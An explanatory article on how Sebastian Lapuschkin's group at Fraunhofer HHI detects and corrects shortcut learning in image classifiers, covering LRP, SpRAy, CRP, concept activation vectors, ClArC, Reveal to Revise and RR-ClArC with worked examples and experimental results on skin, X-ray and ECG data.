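# Reveal to Revise and gradient penalties in latent space: how Sebastian Lapuschkin's group corrects biased image models

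## What is shortcut learning, and which tools did the group start from?

Shortcut learning is when a machine-learning model reaches right answers through a feature that has nothing to do with the task. Sebastian Lapuschkin's group at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin builds methods that find such features in image models and train the models to ignore them. Much of the work uses photographs of skin lesions, which a model has to classify as malignant or benign. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions in these photographs, so a model can learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that the lesion is benign.

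The photographs come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, which pools images from independent groups. One group studied moles in children and placed large coloured patches next to healthy lesions, according to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025). In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. They describe the patches as colour calibration charts. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, and the Berlin group call them band-aids.

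Nauta and colleagues trained a standard classifier on these images. On the full test set, it recognised 90% of the malignant lesions and 75% of the benign ones. It got 99.9% of the benign lesions with a patch right, but only 54% of those without. Some of that gap may exist because the lesions with patches were easier to classify, since the classifier still got 79% of them right after the researchers digitally painted skin over the patches. The more dangerous error was missing malignant lesions. When the researchers pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions, the share that the classifier recognised as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Painting plain skin over the same spots caused no such fall, so the drop came from the patches and not from hiding the skin beneath them.

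An ordinary accuracy test misses this. Developers usually split one collection of images at random, train on the larger part and measure accuracy on the rest, so the test images have the same quirks as the training images. No malignant lesion in the collection has a patch next to it, so the test never includes the case where the shortcut does harm. It does include many benign lesions with a patch, and the shortcut gives the right answer for those.

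Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the same thing with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could classify these images equally well by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by position. Test images with the same layout cannot show which rule it learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy dropped to chance because the network had learned to go by position.

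A spurious feature, like the band-aid, correlates with the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task. It is also an artifact if it comes from how people collected or processed the data, as with a ruler, a pen marking or a brightness shift. The Berlin group calls a model's reliance on spurious features Clever Hans behavior, after a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic. Investigators found in 1907 that Hans was reading the questioner's body language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse could not answer without seeing the human's face.

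### The people and the papers

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced the name "Clever Hans" into the group's work in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They examined an image classifier with excellent test accuracy on horses and found that it relied mostly on a source tag in the corner of the picture. About one in five horse images in the dataset had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag out weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

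The 2019 study looked for shortcuts. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) went on to correct the models, with a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Two later papers build on that work, both with Frederik Pahde and Maximilian Dreyer as equal first authors and Wojciech Samek and Lapuschkin as senior authors. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) joined detection, correction and re-testing into a repeated four-step cycle. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023), which Christopher Anders co-authored and which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024, added RR-ClArC, a training penalty on the network's internal gradients. The group already had the tools below when it began these two papers.

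### Activations, gradients and fine-tuning

An image network is a chain of layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the pixel values, each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer produces one score for each class. Each number is the activation of one unit. A layer's activations can serve as coordinates that make the image a point in the layer's latent space, which has one dimension per unit. Dreyer and colleagues write a(x) for the activations that an image x produces at a chosen layer, and use "model head" for the later layers, which turn a(x) into class scores.

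Suppose the chosen layer has only two units, the first responding to band-aids and the second to the lesion itself. Suppose also that the head computes the score for "benign" as 3 times the first activation plus 0.5 times the second. An image with activations (5, 2) then gets a score of 3 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 16, 15 of which comes from the band-aid.

A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes with each number it depends on. For the toy head the gradient is (3, 0.5), so one more unit of band-aid activation raises the score by 3. In a real network the gradient differs from image to image. Training also uses gradients. It calculates how the prediction error would change with each weight (such as the 3 and 0.5 here), then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

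Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually for a short time and often with the early layers frozen. Nauta and colleagues made their skin classifier by fine-tuning only the final layers of a pre-trained VGG16, a standard image network.

### LRP, SpRAy and CRP

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. It starts from the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each one contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it arrives at the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the rule as

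R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

where R_j is the relevance of unit j and z_ij is the contribution of the lower unit i to it. If a unit has relevance 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units below, these get relevance 4 and 2. Nothing disappears on the way down, so the relevances of all pixels add up to the output score. Drawn over the image, they form a heatmap. It was such a heatmap that showed the classifier's "horse" predictions resting on the source tag.

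LRP divides the score the network gave among its units, and a unit's relevance is its share of that score. The gradient instead describes how the score would change if the unit's activation changed. In the toy network, the band-aid unit has a relevance of 15 for an image with activations (5, 2) and 0 for an image without a band-aid, with activations (0, 2). Its gradient is 3 for both images.

Each heatmap explains only one image, and nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of them. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), also from the 2019 study, computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, and automatically clusters them by similarity. A person then looks at the clusters. For the horse images, Lapuschkin and colleagues got four clusters: horse and rider, source tag in upright pictures, source tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding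 equipment. SpRAy also revealed a shortcut they had missed when inspecting heatmaps by hand. A second network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky.

Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to datasets with many classes by ranking the classes by how cleanly their clusters separate. They also ran it on relevances inside the network instead of on pixels. In a test with handwritten digits, where they had coloured a fifth of the images of one digit, SpRAy revealed most of the shortcuts but missed the one for the digit 8, even though colour clearly disrupted that network's predictions. A person still has to judge what each cluster means. Among photographs of swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters were valid pictures, and only the third, of bare male torsos, was a shortcut.

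Heatmaps are also limited because they show where in an image the network detected something but not what it detected. If the eye region of a face is bright, the reason could be wrinkles or the colour of the iris. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which runs LRP through one part of the network at a time. CRP selects a channel (a set of units that apply the same filter across the whole image) and blocks the relevance flowing through the other channels of that layer, which produces a heatmap for this channel alone. To show what the channel stands for, CRP also finds the images in which the channel had the most relevance. Researchers had previously picked the images that activated the channel most strongly, but a channel can be highly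 active without affecting the prediction.

In one example, the heatmap for a picture of a safe lit up in a band across the middle, over a watermark. CRP traced this to several channels that respond to the white strokes of letters. One of them also mattered for whistles, mops, screws and can openers, because many pictures in those classes have similar watermarks, some hard to see with the naked eye. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, which are legitimate uses.

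Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people. They showed participants explanations from two classifiers, one of which relied on a black border around the image, and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. With CRP, participants answered correctly in 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of those where it had not. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, the figures were 75% and 53%, and guessing would give 50%. The participants knew which artifact to look for, so the study is weak evidence about whether the explanations help people find an unknown one. Participants also rated the CRP explanations as the least clear.

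### Concept Activation Vectors and ClArC

SpRAy and CRP both leave the researcher with a set of images that contain the artifact. To correct a network, the group needs to know where the artifact lies in latent space. It uses a Concept Activation Vector (CAV), an idea from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collect images that show a concept, for example stripes, and random images for comparison, and record the activations of both sets at one layer. A simple linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of points. The CAV is the direction at right angles to that boundary, and points towards the striped images. For a band-aid CAV one set has band-aids and the other does not. (*From Hope to Safety* replaces the classifier with another calculation, the signal-CAV.)

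Computing a concept activation vector (CAV) requires only a yes-or-no label for whether each image contains the artifact, whereas Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), an older correction method, needs a mask that marks the artifact's pixels. A CAV can also represent a change in brightness, which has no specific location in the image.

ClArC moves the activations along the CAV. Pahde and colleagues write the step as

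a'(x) = a(x) + γ(x)h

where h is the CAV and γ(x) is a number that sets how far to move, separately for each image. The two versions of ClArC differ in how they choose it.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) sets γ(x) so that the image's value along h becomes the average for clean images. In the toy network, the band-aid direction is h = (1, 0). If clean images average 1 along h, the image with activations (5, 2) needs γ(x) = 1 − 5 = −4, and its new activations are (5, 2) − 4 × (1, 0) = (1, 2). The score for "benign" falls from 16 to 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, while the activation for the lesion stays at 2. P-ClArC makes this correction at every prediction and changes no weights, so it needs no further training. But it assumes that all other concepts lie at right angles to the CAV, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. If the first unit also responded to something in the lesion, P-ClArC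 would also replace that response with the clean average.

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) does the opposite and chooses γ(x) so that the image gets the average value of images with the artifact. If that average is 6, a malignant lesion without a band-aid and with activations (1, 2) moves to (6, 2). The unchanged head then gives it a "benign" score of 19 instead of 4, so the shift is useful only as part of fine-tuning. The image keeps its correct label, "malignant", so the high score counts as an error and training adjusts the weights that caused it. When Anders and colleagues used A-ClArC in latent space, they applied the shift to a random half of the activations. High values along h then occurred in every class, and the later layers had to use other features to tell the classes apart. They froze the layers up to the chosen one, because if those layers changed, the artifact might no longer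 lie along h.

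## How does Reveal to Revise find and correct a shortcut?

Reveal to Revise is a cycle of four steps. A developer finds a shortcut, marks where the artifact appears, corrects the model and tests it again, then repeats the steps with the corrected model. Pahde and colleagues designed the cycle in 2023 so that each step produces what the next one needs. For example, a developer who discovers that a model uses band-aids as a shortcut no longer has to outline hundreds of them by hand before correcting the model.

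### From a suspicious pattern to a mask

If a skin classifier relies on band-aids, SpRAy, which clusters explanations, can reveal this by placing images with band-aids in their own cluster. CRP, which explains single channels, can reveal it through a channel whose most relevant images all show band-aids.

The cluster's members, or the channel's top images, then become the first images with the label "contains a band-aid". The developer fits a CAV, h, that separates their activations from those of other images. The next task is to find the band-aid's pixels. Ordinary LRP starts from the class score, so its heatmap would show the lesion as well. Pahde and colleagues start LRP at the CAV's layer instead, with the relevances

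R(x) = a(x) ∘ h

where ∘ multiplies two lists number by number. In the two-unit toy network, activations of (5, 2) and a band-aid direction of (1, 0) give starting relevances of (5, 0). The band-aid unit gets everything and the lesion unit nothing. LRP then continues down to the pixels as usual. The resulting heatmap explains why the CAV's linear classifier detected a band-aid, whatever the network predicted about the lesion.

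A threshold turns the heatmap into a mask, with 1 for pixels of the artifact and 0 for all others. The mask sets which pixels a training penalty covers. It also lets the developer measure how much relevance the artifact still receives, and cut out band-aids to paste into other images.

### Penalties on the artifact's pixels

Besides the two ClArC methods, the 2023 experiments tested RRR and CDEP, which use the mask. Both fine-tune the model on its usual classification error plus a penalty, and a number λ sets the penalty's weight. For RRR, which Andrew Ross and two co-authors proposed in 2017, the penalty is

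L_RRR = ‖∇ₓ L_CE(f(x), y) ∘ M(x)‖²

Here L_CE is the classification error (cross-entropy), ∇ₓ L_CE is its gradient with respect to the pixels, y is the correct label and M(x) is the mask. Multiplying the gradient by the mask removes its values outside the artifact, and the penalty is the sum of the squares of the remaining values. The penalty reaches zero when small changes to the artifact's pixels no longer affect the error.

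Gradients in deep networks vary a lot in size, which makes this penalty unstable. Pahde and colleagues therefore used the cosine similarity between the gradient and the mask:

L_RRR = (|∇ₓ f(x)_p| · M(x)) / (‖∇ₓ f(x)_p‖ ‖M(x)‖)

where f(x)_p is the score of the predicted class. Suppose an image has one band-aid pixel and one lesion pixel, with gradients of 4 and 3. The squared penalty is 16 and the cosine penalty is 4/5 = 0.8. If both gradients shrink tenfold, the squared penalty drops to 0.16 although the model relies on the band-aid as much as before relative to the lesion. The cosine penalty stays at 0.8 and falls only if the gradient moves away from the band-aid.

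CDEP (Contextual Decomposition Explanation Penalization), by Rieger and colleagues, scores the importance of groups of pixels without using gradients. As the image passes through the network, it splits each activation into a part that comes from the masked pixels and a part that comes from the rest. The penalty grows with the artifact's share of the importance.

### The 2023 experiments

Pahde and colleagues tested the cycle on the 25,331 skin photographs of ISIC 2019, which fall into eight classes, and on 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which a model has to sort into five groups by bone age. They trained three standard networks, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, on each dataset. Besides studying the artifacts already in the data, they added their own by writing the words "Clever Hans" on 10% of the melanoma photographs and on half of the X-rays from the youngest group, varying the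 size, position and rotation. To correct a network, they fine-tuned only its last dense layers (in which every unit takes input from all units of the layer below) for 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. They fine-tuned the uncorrected baseline in the same way but without a penalty.

Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand in an X-ray to show which side of the body it is. The dataset's images are scaled so that all hands are a similar size, which makes the letter look bigger next to a small child's hand, and a network can use the letter's size as a shortcut to estimate age. Pahde and colleagues used CRP to find channels that respond to the "L", but they found no SpRAy cluster for it. They conclude that a developer should use both methods.

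To build a biased test set for a real artifact, they used the computed masks to cut the artifact out of random images, then pasted it into test images. They scored the networks with F1, which combines the share of a class's images that the network classifies correctly and the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. The table gives their results for band-aids in VGG-16 and for the planted text in EfficientNet-B0. CDEP has no EfficientNet result because the existing code did not work with that network.

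| Correction | Band-aid relevance (%) | Biased F1 | Original F1 | Planted-text relevance (%) | Biased F1 | Original F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 59.7 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 38.8 | 84.7 |
| RRR | 14.3 | 64.2 | 71.8 | 24.6 | 65.8 | 83.3 |
| CDEP | 23.7 | 62.8 | 73.9 | – | – | – |
| P-ClArC | 41.9 | 61.8 | 74.0 | 62.5 | 38.7 | 84.4 |
| A-ClArC | 42.8 | 62.4 | 70.3 | 65.6 | 72.4 | 81.4 |

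RRR cut the relevance of band-aids by more than two thirds, but F1 rose by only 4.5 points on the biased set and fell by 2.1 on the original set. The drop in relevance probably overstates the improvement, because RRR penalizes gradients inside the mask and the test measures a closely related quantity, relevance, inside the same kind of mask. The biased F1 may understate the improvement. A pasted band-aid can cover part of the lesion, so even a model that ignored band-aids completely might do worse on these images.

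A-ClArC shows the reverse pattern. In EfficientNet it raised F1 on the biased set from 38.8 to 72.4, while the text's relevance went from 63.9% to 65.6%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that ClArC encourages the model to develop other strategies rather than directly penalizing its use of the artifact. Relevance also concerns the score of one class, whereas a prediction depends on how the classes compare. If fine-tuning taught the toy network to add 15 points to both "malignant" and "benign" whenever it detects a band-aid, LRP would still assign 15 points of the "benign" score to the band-aid, even though the band-aid would no longer affect which class wins. A heatmap is therefore weak evidence of whether a correction worked, whether or not it still highlights the artifact, while the biased test set measures the model's behaviour directly.

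The same correction also lowered F1 on the original images by 3.3 points. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) later tested A-ClArC on planted patterns and likewise found that it reduced reliance on the artifact but lowered accuracy both with and without the artifact.

RRR gave the most consistent results across networks and artifacts, though not always the best. The hardest case was VGG-16 on skin images with planted text, where the uncorrected network had a biased F1 of 7.7. RRR raised this to 39.2, and no other method got above 12.5. Pahde and colleagues think the artifact's signal was too strong for a correction that retrains only the end of the network. On the hand X-rays, A-ClArC raised VGG-16's biased F1 from 16.2 to 55.1, while RRR raised it to 44.6.

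### Three rounds, and when to stop

Pahde and colleagues then ran the cycle repeatedly on the VGG-16 skin classifier, using RRR against skin markers (ink that dermatologists draw on the skin), then band-aids, then rulers. They kept each earlier penalty in place during later rounds. The training images still contain all of these correlations, so the model can still lower its ordinary classification error by using them. Without the old penalties, fine-tuning against rulers could bring back the band-aid shortcut.

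After three rounds, relevance had fallen from 18.4% to 14.6% for skin markers, from 45.5% to 15.7% for band-aids and from 24.2% to 8.5% for rulers. Biased F1 rose by only 0.7, 3.7 and 3.5 points respectively, and original F1 stayed at about 74. Correcting for skin markers alone also lowered the relevance of band-aids, from 45.5% to 35.0%, possibly because the network represents the two with overlapping features. Correcting for rulers raised the relevance of skin markers slightly, from 12.8% to 14.6%, even with the skin-marker penalty still in place. Pahde and colleagues report no run without the earlier penalties, so the experiment doesn't show how much those penalties helped.

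The cycle ends when the detection step finds no further weakness, so any shortcut that detection misses stays in the model. A developer who had used SpRAy alone on the X-rays would have stopped with the "L" shortcut intact. Detection can also stop finding a shortcut while the model still uses it. After the second round, the band-aid images no longer formed a cluster in SpRAy, although band-aids still received 16.8% of the relevance.

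The test for real artifacts is also weak because it relies on the same localization method as the training masks. If the masks miss the edge of every band-aid, RRR does not penalize the model for using the edge, the relevance measurement leaves it out, and the pasted band-aids lack it. The model could then keep using the edge and still pass the test. The planted text partly avoids this problem because the researchers inserted it into the test images themselves.

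### The 2025 extension

In 2025 Pahde and colleagues published an extension in the journal *Machine Learning* that concentrates on the first two steps of the cycle. They used four medical datasets and planted an artifact in one class of each:

- a black circle, like the view through a microscope, in 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019;
- a timestamp in 10% of the images showing disease in HyperKvasir, a collection of pictures from inside the digestive tract;
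- extra brightness in 10% of the chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart in CheXpert;
- static noise in the first second of one channel in half of the heart recordings (ECGs) showing a thickened left ventricle in PTB-XL.

The researchers knew which pixels the circle and the timestamp covered, so they could check the computed masks. They divided the area where the computed and true masks overlap by the total area the two masks cover. For the timestamp, this ratio reached 0.60 in VGG-16 and 0.68 in ResNet-50 at the best layer. For the circle, it never exceeded 0.16 because both networks responded only to the circle's border.

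Poor masks did surprisingly little harm in VGG-16. In the appendix by Pahde and colleagues, RRR with computed masks raised accuracy on images with the black circle from 25% to 73%, the same as with perfect masks. For the timestamp, accuracy was 95% with computed masks and 96% with perfect ones. The gap was larger in ResNet-50, where computed masks gave 43% against 51% for the circle and 76% against 82% for the timestamp. A mask of the border may be enough if the network uses only the border. The evaluation does not reuse the computed masks, which removes the worry about circularity for the two planted artifacts, but not for band-aids or rulers.

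The detection results support using several methods. SpRAy easily revealed the brightness shift, but the pictures that illustrate individual units did not make it recognisable. The static noise formed a SpRAy cluster, but not an unusual one, because half of the class had the noise. To find such dominant shortcuts, Pahde and colleagues recommend a third method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which describes a model's typical strategies for a class. PCX can also miss shortcuts. The accuracy of a vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and combines information across all of them) fell from 93% to 42% when every HyperKvasir image had a timestamp, yet PCX showed no strategy centred on the timestamp.

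#### Finding the images that nobody labelled

A SpRAy cluster rarely contains every image with the artifact, and the images it misses end up in the comparison set, where they distort the CAV. The extension therefore uses the first CAV to search for more. It gives each image a bias score

s(x) = hᵀa(x)

which is the image's value along the CAV. In the toy network, the image with activations (5, 2) scores 5 and one with (0, 2) scores 0. A person checks the highest-scoring images without an artifact label and corrects the labels. The developer then refits the CAV and repeats the search until the labels stop changing.

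Pahde and colleagues measured the ranking by average precision, which is 1 when every image with the artifact ranks above every image without it. At the tenth convolutional layer of VGG-16, the CAV scored 1.00 for band-aids and 0.93 for rulers, compared with 0.29 and 0.68 for the best single unit. Single units occasionally scored higher, as in the last block of ResNet-50, where one scored 0.95 for pacemakers and the CAV scored 0.77. The search also found rulers, pacemakers and barely visible ink in images not labelled as containing them. These scores are for one CAV's ranking, so they do not measure how much each further round of relabelling improves it.

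How well the method finds an artifact depends heavily on the choice of layer. For pacemakers in VGG-16, average precision was 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 at the tenth. For timestamps, the fourth layer was the best of the four tested at ranking the affected images but produced the worst pixel masks. A developer has to choose the layer by trial and error, and no layer is guaranteed to separate the artifact with a flat boundary, as a CAV requires.

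#### Corrections in newer networks and in ECGs

Pahde and colleagues compared three correction methods, RRR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. RR-ClArC penalizes gradients in latent space instead of at the pixels. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50 on clean and biased test images. In these tests, RRR used perfect masks, and it has no result for brightness because a brightness shift covers the whole image.

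| Correction | Circle: clean / biased (%) | Timestamp: clean / biased (%) | Brightness: clean / biased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 28 | 97 / 62 | 81 / 44 |
| RRR | 84 / 51 | 97 / 82 | – |
| P-ClArC | 82 / 59 | 83 / 92 | 72 / 76 |
| RR-ClArC | 86 / 76 | 97 / 96 | 82 / 79 |

RR-ClArC nearly eliminated the accuracy gap between clean and biased images for the timestamp and the brightness shift. However, the ranking of the methods depends on the network. In VGG-16, RRR reached 73% accuracy on biased images for the circle, compared with 64% for RR-ClArC. P-ClArC reduced that network's accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%.

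Adding the noise to the ECGs lowered overall accuracy only from 96% to 94%, but raised the rate of false alarms for a thickened ventricle from 0% to 43%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little to correct. RRR reduced the false alarm rate on noisy recordings to 32%, RR-ClArC to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%.

The abstract lists vision transformers among the models in which the researchers mitigated the biases, but the appendix only partly supports this. RRR with perfect masks raised the transformer's accuracy from 27% to 59% on images with the circle and from 42% to 54% on images with the timestamp. With RR-ClArC, accuracy was only 31% and 42%, even though the method reduced the model's average sensitivity along the CAV to 0.00, as intended. Most likely, the CAV did not capture everything in the network that carries the artifact. Masks are also harder to compute for transformers.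 Pahde and colleagues had no reliable way to pass relevance back through these models, so they used a coarser method that scores whole patches of similar pixels.

#### How much work is left for people

The abstract of *Reveal to Revise* describes correction "with a minimal amount of human interaction". Pahde and colleagues wrote in 2025 that every step is semi-automated and requires supervision by domain experts, who have to validate unusual concepts, inspect the images that the search returns and decide what the model should unlearn. Both statements can be true if the first refers to drawing masks and labelling images. The cycle reduces that labour, but it does not replace medical judgement. Unusual reasoning can be valid but seldom needed. The researchers found several unusual concepts in the melanoma classifier, including rulers and a bluish tint. Anyone can tell that a ruler is not evidence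 of cancer, but it takes a dermatologist to decide whether the tint comes from the camera or the lesion.

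## How does penalizing gradients in latent space remove a bias?

RR-ClArC (Right Reason ClArC) fine-tunes a model with a penalty that makes the model's output insensitive to small movements along an artifact's CAV. Dreyer and colleagues designed it to fill two gaps in the earlier methods.

For a brightness shift, RRR needs a mask that covers the whole image, including the lesion, so it penalizes the model for relying on useful features as well as on the artifact.

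A-ClArC and P-ClArC only change activations and do not directly penalize the model for using the artifact. They make this change before the head computes any class score, so they can't correct one class without affecting the others.

### The penalty

For a model with a single output, the penalty is

L_RR = (∇ₐ f̃(a(x)) · h)²

where f̃ is the model head, ∇ₐ f̃ is the gradient of its output with respect to the activations, and h is the CAV. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. As with RRR, λ sets the penalty's weight during fine-tuning.

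The quantity in brackets is a directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along h. In the two-unit toy network, the gradient is (3, 0.5) and the band-aid CAV is (1, 0), so the derivative is 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 and the penalty is 9. The penalty pushes the weight of 3 towards zero and does not affect the weight of 0.5. If the first weight reaches zero, the "benign" score of the image with activations (5, 2) falls from 16 to 1. The penalty also works on images without a band-aid, because the toy network's gradient is the same for them.

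A derivative only describes the effect of tiny changes in the activations, whereas a real band-aid changes them a lot. Because the head of a real network is nonlinear, it can have zero gradient in the artifact's direction at every training image and still respond to the artifact at points between those images.

As with A-ClArC, all layers up to and including the CAV's layer stay frozen so that the artifact's direction does not change.

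The developer also has to choose λ. Accuracy on biased images rises with λ up to a point, then falls as the penalty starts to damage the model. Dreyer and colleagues tried values from 50 to 10¹². For the hand X-rays, the best value was 10⁸ in VGG-16 and 5 × 10¹¹ in EfficientNet-B0, so a value that suits one network may be useless for another.

### Several classes at once

A classifier has one score per class, and each score has its own sensitivity to the artifact. RR-ClArC combines them with a vector m, which holds one number per class:

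L_RR = (∇ₐ [m · f̃(a(x))] · h)²

If sᵢ is the sensitivity of class i, the penalty equals (Σᵢ mᵢsᵢ)². If every mᵢ is 1, sensitivities with opposite signs can cancel. For example, if a band-aid raises the "benign" score by 3 and lowers the "malignant" score by 3, the penalty is zero even though the band-aid strongly favours "benign".

Dreyer and colleagues therefore set each mᵢ to +1 or −1 at random, separately for each image. In the example, the two signs agree half the time, which gives a penalty of 0, and differ half the time, which gives (3 + 3)² = 36. The average is 18, or 3² + (−3)². For any number of classes, the expected penalty is Σᵢ sᵢ², because mᵢmⱼ averages zero for two different classes and mᵢ² is always 1. This sum is zero only if no class responds to the artifact.

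Calculating that sum directly would require a separate gradient for every class, and ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, has 1,000 classes. With random signs, one gradient per image is enough. In the tests on VGG-16, random signs corrected the model only slightly better than setting every mᵢ to 1.

### Why the direction matters

The penalty makes the head less sensitive to changes in the activations only along h. It therefore works only if h is the direction in which the artifact moves the activations, and the linear classifier usually used to compute a CAV can produce a different direction.

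Suppose the first unit's activation is the artifact plus noise, and the second unit's activation is the same noise. Noise here means anything unrelated to the artifact, such as skin tone. Two images without the artifact might have activations (1, 1) and (4, 4), and the same images with it (3, 1) and (6, 4). The first activation alone does not separate the two groups, since it is 4 for one clean image and 3 for one with the artifact. Subtracting the second activation from the first removes the noise and gives 0 for the clean images and 2 for those with the artifact. A classifier therefore uses the direction (1, −1). But adding the artifact moves each image's activations by (2, 0), along the direction (1, 0).

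Suppose the head computes 3a₁ + 2a₂. Its sensitivity along (1, −1) is 3 − 2 = 1, and the smallest weight change that removes it gives 2.5a₁ + 2.5a₂. The penalty is then zero, but each unit of the artifact still adds 2.5 to the score, down from 3. The sensitivity along (1, 0) is 3, and removing it leaves 2a₂, which doesn't depend on the artifact.

Dreyer and colleagues use the signal-CAV, which avoids this problem:

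h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

The label t is 1 for images with the artifact and 0 for the rest. ā and t̄ are averages, and the sum runs over all labelled images. For the four images above, the formula gives (2, 0). With yes-or-no labels, the signal-CAV points from the average activation of the clean images to that of the images with the artifact, and noise that is equally common in both groups cancels out.

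Noise that is more common in one group does not cancel out. If band-aids appeared mostly on children, the signal-CAV would also pick up whatever else distinguishes children's skin. Dreyer and colleagues compute each CAV from images of one class, for example melanomas with and without the artifact, which at least keeps differences between diseases out of the CAV.

To check the directions, they added an artifact to clean images, recorded how the activations changed and measured the cosine similarity between this change and each CAV. In VGG-16, the signal-CAV's similarity to the average change was above 90% on all three datasets with inserted artifacts. For CAVs from the four kinds of classifier they tried, it was below 60%. The similarity to the change in a single image was lower for every CAV, partly because some insertions, such as a black timestamp on a dark background, hardly affect the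 image.

On these three datasets, the heatmaps for all the compared CAVs highlighted the artifact about equally well. A developer who checks a CAV only by its heatmap could therefore correct the model along a poor direction.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) renamed the signal-CAV the Pattern-CAV and proved that noise shared between units can pull a classifier away from the true direction, as in the example above. Also, if one unit's activations become a thousand times larger, logistic regression gives that unit a weight a thousand times smaller, even though the artifact now changes that unit's activations more. However, classifiers separated images with and without a concept better than Pattern-CAVs did, so they may still be better for detecting artifacts.

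They also ran RR-ClArC with each kind of CAV. The table shows accuracy on biased test images for the best of the four classifiers in each case.

| Network | Brightness in X-rays (%): uncorrected / best classifier / Pattern-CAV | Timestamp in skin images (%): uncorrected / best classifier / Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 50 / 70 / 75 | 28 / 37 / 69 |
| ResNet-50 | 48 / 55 / 59 | 51 / 69 / 71 |
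| EfficientNet-B0 | 46 / 75 / 75 | 55 / 67 / 72 |
| Vision transformer | 38 / 62 / 61 | 67 / 72 / 73 |

The Pattern-CAV did much better than the best of the four classifiers for timestamps in VGG-16, but elsewhere the best classifier matched it or came within five points. However, a developer would not know in advance which classifier is best. For brightness in the vision transformer, logistic regression reached 62% and lasso only 39%. For real band-aids the choice hardly mattered, because the uncorrected networks lost little accuracy when Pahde and colleagues pasted band-aids into the images.

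### The 2024 experiments

Dreyer and colleagues compared RR-ClArC with RRR, A-ClArC and P-ClArC on four datasets and three networks. They inserted artifacts into one class of three datasets:

- In the hand X-rays, they brightened 20% of the images from one age group, moving every pixel 30% of the way to white.
- In ISIC 2019, they hid a text message in the last two or three bits of the pixel values of about a tenth of the melanoma images. The change is hardly visible.
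- In ImageNet, they put a timestamp on half of the pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. They also put it on 0.1% of the images from all classes and labelled these "tench", to make the shortcut more tempting.

The fourth dataset, CelebA, consists of celebrity photographs and has a real bias. Many of the dark-haired men wear suits, so a network trained to detect blonde hair can treat a collar as evidence that someone isn't blonde.

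The researchers fine-tuned every network for 10 epochs, including the uncorrected baseline. Every image in the biased test set had the artifact. For CelebA, this set consisted of the test photographs that show a collar, so its clean and biased sets contain different pictures. The table gives accuracy on clean and biased images, and compares RR-ClArC with whichever other method did best on the biased set.

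| Network and data | Uncorrected: clean / biased (%) | Best other method: clean / biased (%) | RR-ClArC: clean / biased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, X-rays | 78.8 / 49.8 | P-ClArC: 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| VGG-16, ISIC | 76.2 / 34.9 | A-ClArC: 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 68.7 / 43.5 | P-ClArC: 68.3 / 62.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| VGG-16, CelebA | 93.7 / 82.8 | RRR: 93.7 / 91.2 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
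| ResNet-18, X-rays | 75.1 / 46.3 | P-ClArC: 75.0 / 70.7 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 81.8 / 56.8 | A-ClArC: 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 66.7 / 52.9 | A-ClArC: 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 96.8 / 58.3 | RRR: 95.5 / 74.7 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
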